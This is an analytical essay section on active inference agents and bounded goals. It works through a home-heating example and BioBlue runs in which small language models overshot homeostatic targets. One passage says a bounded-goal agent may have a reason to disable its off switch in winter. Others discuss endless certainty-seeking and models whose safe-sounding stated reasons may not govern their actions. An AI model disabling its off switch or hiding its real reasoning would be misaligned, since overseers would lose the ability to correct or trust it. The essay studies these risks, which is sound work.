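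The more serious failures came with two variables. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both within range for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second when it was already too high, and finished 227 units above the target. In another run, the trouble began by step 8, and the model later raised its intake by 5 units at a time. At step 99 it consumed 325 units with the level 10,984 above the target, earning 325 points for consumption and losing 109,840 for the excess. If the level falls by one unit a step on average, as it does without any intake in the single-variable task, returning to the target would take about 11,000 steps.

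In the task with diminishing returns, the model divides ten units a step between two totals that start at 110 and 120. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave more and more to the smaller total, and by step 7 the totals were 149 and 151. It kept increasing the first total's share, giving it all ten units from step 11, and the run ended at 1,076 and 154. The last ten units earned 0.9 but would have earned 6.3 if added to the other total, and the imbalance reduced the score by another 460. Hinting in the instructions that balance was beneficial improved performance, but both models still sometimes failed.

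Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each failure occurred. They selected runs to illustrate the kinds of failure, and note that some runs succeeded throughout. Both models are small and date from 2024, so current models may behave differently. GPT-4o mini would have passed a 30-step test in the run where it failed after step 40, so a short test can miss the problem.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose write that the failures resemble those of a runaway optimiser, though they make no claim about the mechanism. One of their hypotheses is that the models copy their own recent actions. This seems the better explanation of the accelerating run, because the intakes of 20, 25, 30 and 35 look like a continued number series, and an agent that maximised its total reward would have stopped eating. The consumption reward may also have contributed, because the model received it for every unit and its instructions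 were to optimise for the best rewards.

These results count more against the assumption that describing a goal to a language model gives it that goal than against bounded goals. An active inference agent scores its plans against P* at every step, so its past actions can't gradually replace its goal as long as P* stays fixed.

### Whether a bounded goal stops the search for certainty

Even an agent that wants only to keep the house between 18 and 24 degrees can always make success a little more likely, for example by buying a spare boiler, then reserve fuel, then a lock for the windows. Whether it has a reason to stop depends on how it uses P*.

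Suppose P* gives a probability of 0.999 to the house being in range and 0.001 to it being out of range. The table compares an agent that minimises risk with one that maximises the expected log preference.

| Predicted chance of being in range | Risk | Expected log preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0141 | −0.0701 |
| 0.999 | 0 | −0.0079 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0007 | −0.0017 |
| 1 | 0.0010 | −0.0010 |

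Raising the chance of being in range from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the risk by 0.014 nats, and raising it any further increases the risk. The agent that minimises risk therefore has no use for the lock once the chance reaches 0.999. The other agent gains from any increase, however small, as does an agent that maximises the chance of being in range. The goal is equally bounded for all three agents, so the risk-minimising agent stops because it is matching a distribution.

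Penalising effort could also stop a maximising agent. But if the penalty covers only the agent's own effort, the agent can build a helper program without the penalty and leave the work to it. An agent that has reached its stopping point gains nothing from such a helper.

The stopping point and the preference for the faulty boiler have the same source. A house that is certain to stay in range has a risk of 0.001 nats, which the agent could remove by letting the house leave the range for about 2.4 hours over a 100-day winter. This incentive is so small that a modest repair bill would outweigh it in either direction.

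Ambiguity is a bigger problem because it has no such stopping point. With the hall thermometer, ambiguity is 0.64 nats in a comfortable house, about 45 times the gain from the last improvement in temperature. An agent that has finished with the boiler can still lower its score by buying better thermometers. If it can never be more than 99% sure that its thermometers are working, it may never reach 0.999 and will keep looking for ways to check them.

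A bounded goal doesn't remove the agent's reason to disable its off switch, either. The agent is indifferent to the switch in July, when the house stays in range by itself, but in January it has a reason to disable the switch, because the house would get too cold if the agent were turned off.

### Caution from expected free energy

Da Costa and colleagues claim that expected free energy makes an agent cautious, because the risk term keeps it away from outcomes that are improbable under P* and reducing ambiguity leads it to gather information before it acts. For example, an assistant might ask a user to clarify a request. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test it with an experiment.

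The claim about risk holds in simple cases. Suppose the agent can heat a cold house slowly or quickly. Its P* is still 0.09 for cold, 0.90 for comfortable and 0.01 for hot.

| | Slow heating | Fast heating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cold | 0.30 | 0 |
| Chance of comfortable | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Chance of hot | 0 | 0.25 |
| Risk under P* | 0.185 | 0.668 |
| Risk with the figures for cold and hot swapped | 0.844 | 0.119 |

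The agent chooses slow heating, although fast heating is more likely to make the house comfortable, because the KL divergence heavily penalises a large chance of a hot house. If the designer had swapped the figures for cold and hot, the same formula would make the agent choose fast heating and overheat the house one time in four. The penalty protects the resident only from bad outcomes to which P* assigns a low probability.

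Even with the right P*, this caution is limited. The risk term adds very little for a small chance of a terrible outcome. In the maze experiments of Torresan and colleagues, it also sometimes favoured policies because the agent's predictions of where they led were uncertain, which isn't caution in the ordinary sense.

A small model in *Active Inference*, the 2026 paper on agency in AI systems, shows an agent looking before it acts. The agent is in a T-shaped maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other, and it must stay on whichever side it chooses. It can also visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so the cue provides one bit of information, or 0.69 nats. Although the agent plans only one step ahead, its best choice is to visit the cue first, because the information itself improves its score.

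Gathering information makes an agent better at getting whatever P* specifies. An agent that preferred shocks would also look at the cue first, gain the same bit of information, and then go to the shock. *Active Inference* points out that an agent that prefers to see the same observation twice in a row may skip the cue and go straight into a trap.

Asking questions has a similar limit. If the heating agent assigns equal probability to the house being cold or not, a truthful answer to "Is it cold in there?" gives it 0.69 nats of information. An answer about whether the resident would prefer 21 degrees gives it none, because no variable in its model depends on that answer. The agent would have a reason to ask about her preference only if it treated her wishes as unknown, as it does in an assistance game.

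*Active Inference* suggests restricting exploration to the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. This would keep the heating agent from studying irrelevant details, but it would also remove any reason to investigate stale air, which P* doesn't cover.

The paper also uses the maze to argue that as an AI system's empowerment grows, people have to shift from controlling it with external limits to shaping its preferences. Empowerment is roughly how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. In the maze, it is zero in a trap, 1 bit at the start and 1.58 bits after the agent has seen the cue. The model includes no external controls, so it can't show that they stop working. And if the preferences might be wrong, it seems unwise to remove the external limits on a more capable agent.

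### Preferences that people can read

To explain an agent's behaviour, an inspector has to understand its scoring formula as well as its beliefs and its P*. *Active Inference* argues that the beliefs and P* are enough to reconstruct why the agent acted as it did, and that unexpected behaviour comes from wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or faulty assumptions in the model, never from the way the agent chooses. That is too strong, since the maze agents that favoured unfamiliar routes did so partly because of the scoring formula.

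The model that demonstrates this transparency has three actions and four observations, and its builders set its beliefs by hand. A large model might have thousands of preferences. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, argues that in a complicated environment such lists of numbers are no easier to understand than a neural network's weights.

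Wen proposes that a language model hold an active inference agent's beliefs and preferences as sentences. The heating agent's preference might be "Keep the resident's rooms between 18 and 24 degrees", and one of its beliefs might be "The thermometer is in the hall". Agents would form a hierarchy with human values at the top, and each agent would pass preferences to those below it. The instructions would include safety constraints that the agents could not change.

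Nobody has built this system. Wen describes the work as conceptual and its predictions as hypothetical. Wen proposes to test the predictions on a set of reasoning puzzles, with added measures of how agents respond to correction and whether they keep their original constraints. Wen warns that a model may learn to produce safe-sounding text that has little connection with what the model does. A mistake in a preference at the top of the hierarchy would also pass to every agent below.

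*BioBlue* gives a reason to heed the warning about text. At every step, its models received written instructions explaining that the penalty-free range had limits or that extra units would earn less and less. These instructions were the same at step 99 of the accelerating run as at step 1, so an inspector who read only them would not have noticed the acceleration. In Wen's design, an inspector could also read the agent's stated reasons for each plan, but would still have to check that those reasons determined its actions.

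If the text does govern behaviour, its usefulness depends on the kind of mistake. Neither a written sentence nor P* shows that a variable is missing, so the reader has to notice the omission. A carer who reads "Keep the rooms between 18 and 24 degrees" is still more likely to ask about fresh air than an engineer who reads three probabilities, because more people can understand the sentence.

The number in P* is the same whether it is meant as a tolerance or a target. An inspector who found 0.09 for cold could discover that the agent was treating a tolerance as a target only by working out how it would choose between the two boilers. Sentences can express the difference, since "the house may be cold 9% of the time" doesn't mean that it should be, but the agent still has to turn the sentence into a score. To check the agent's reasoning, Wen has it rank plans using two versions of expected free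 energy and refine its reasoning until they agree. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, so both can contain the same mistake. If the agent can see the state of the house directly, the faulty boiler ranks first under both. One version gives it a risk of 0 and the reliable boiler a risk of 0.105. In the other, the 0.358 nats of information the agent expects to gain exactly offset the faulty boiler's lower expected log preference.

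Readable beliefs would help most with the thermometer that someone moved to the radiator shelf. If P* covers the state of the rooms, it contains no mistake, and an inspector who read only the preferences would approve them. The mistake is in the observation model, which still assumes that the thermometer is in the hall. Few people could recognise that the model is out of date from a 0.8 probability that a comfortable house gives a middle reading, but the resident could if the assumption were written as a sentence.
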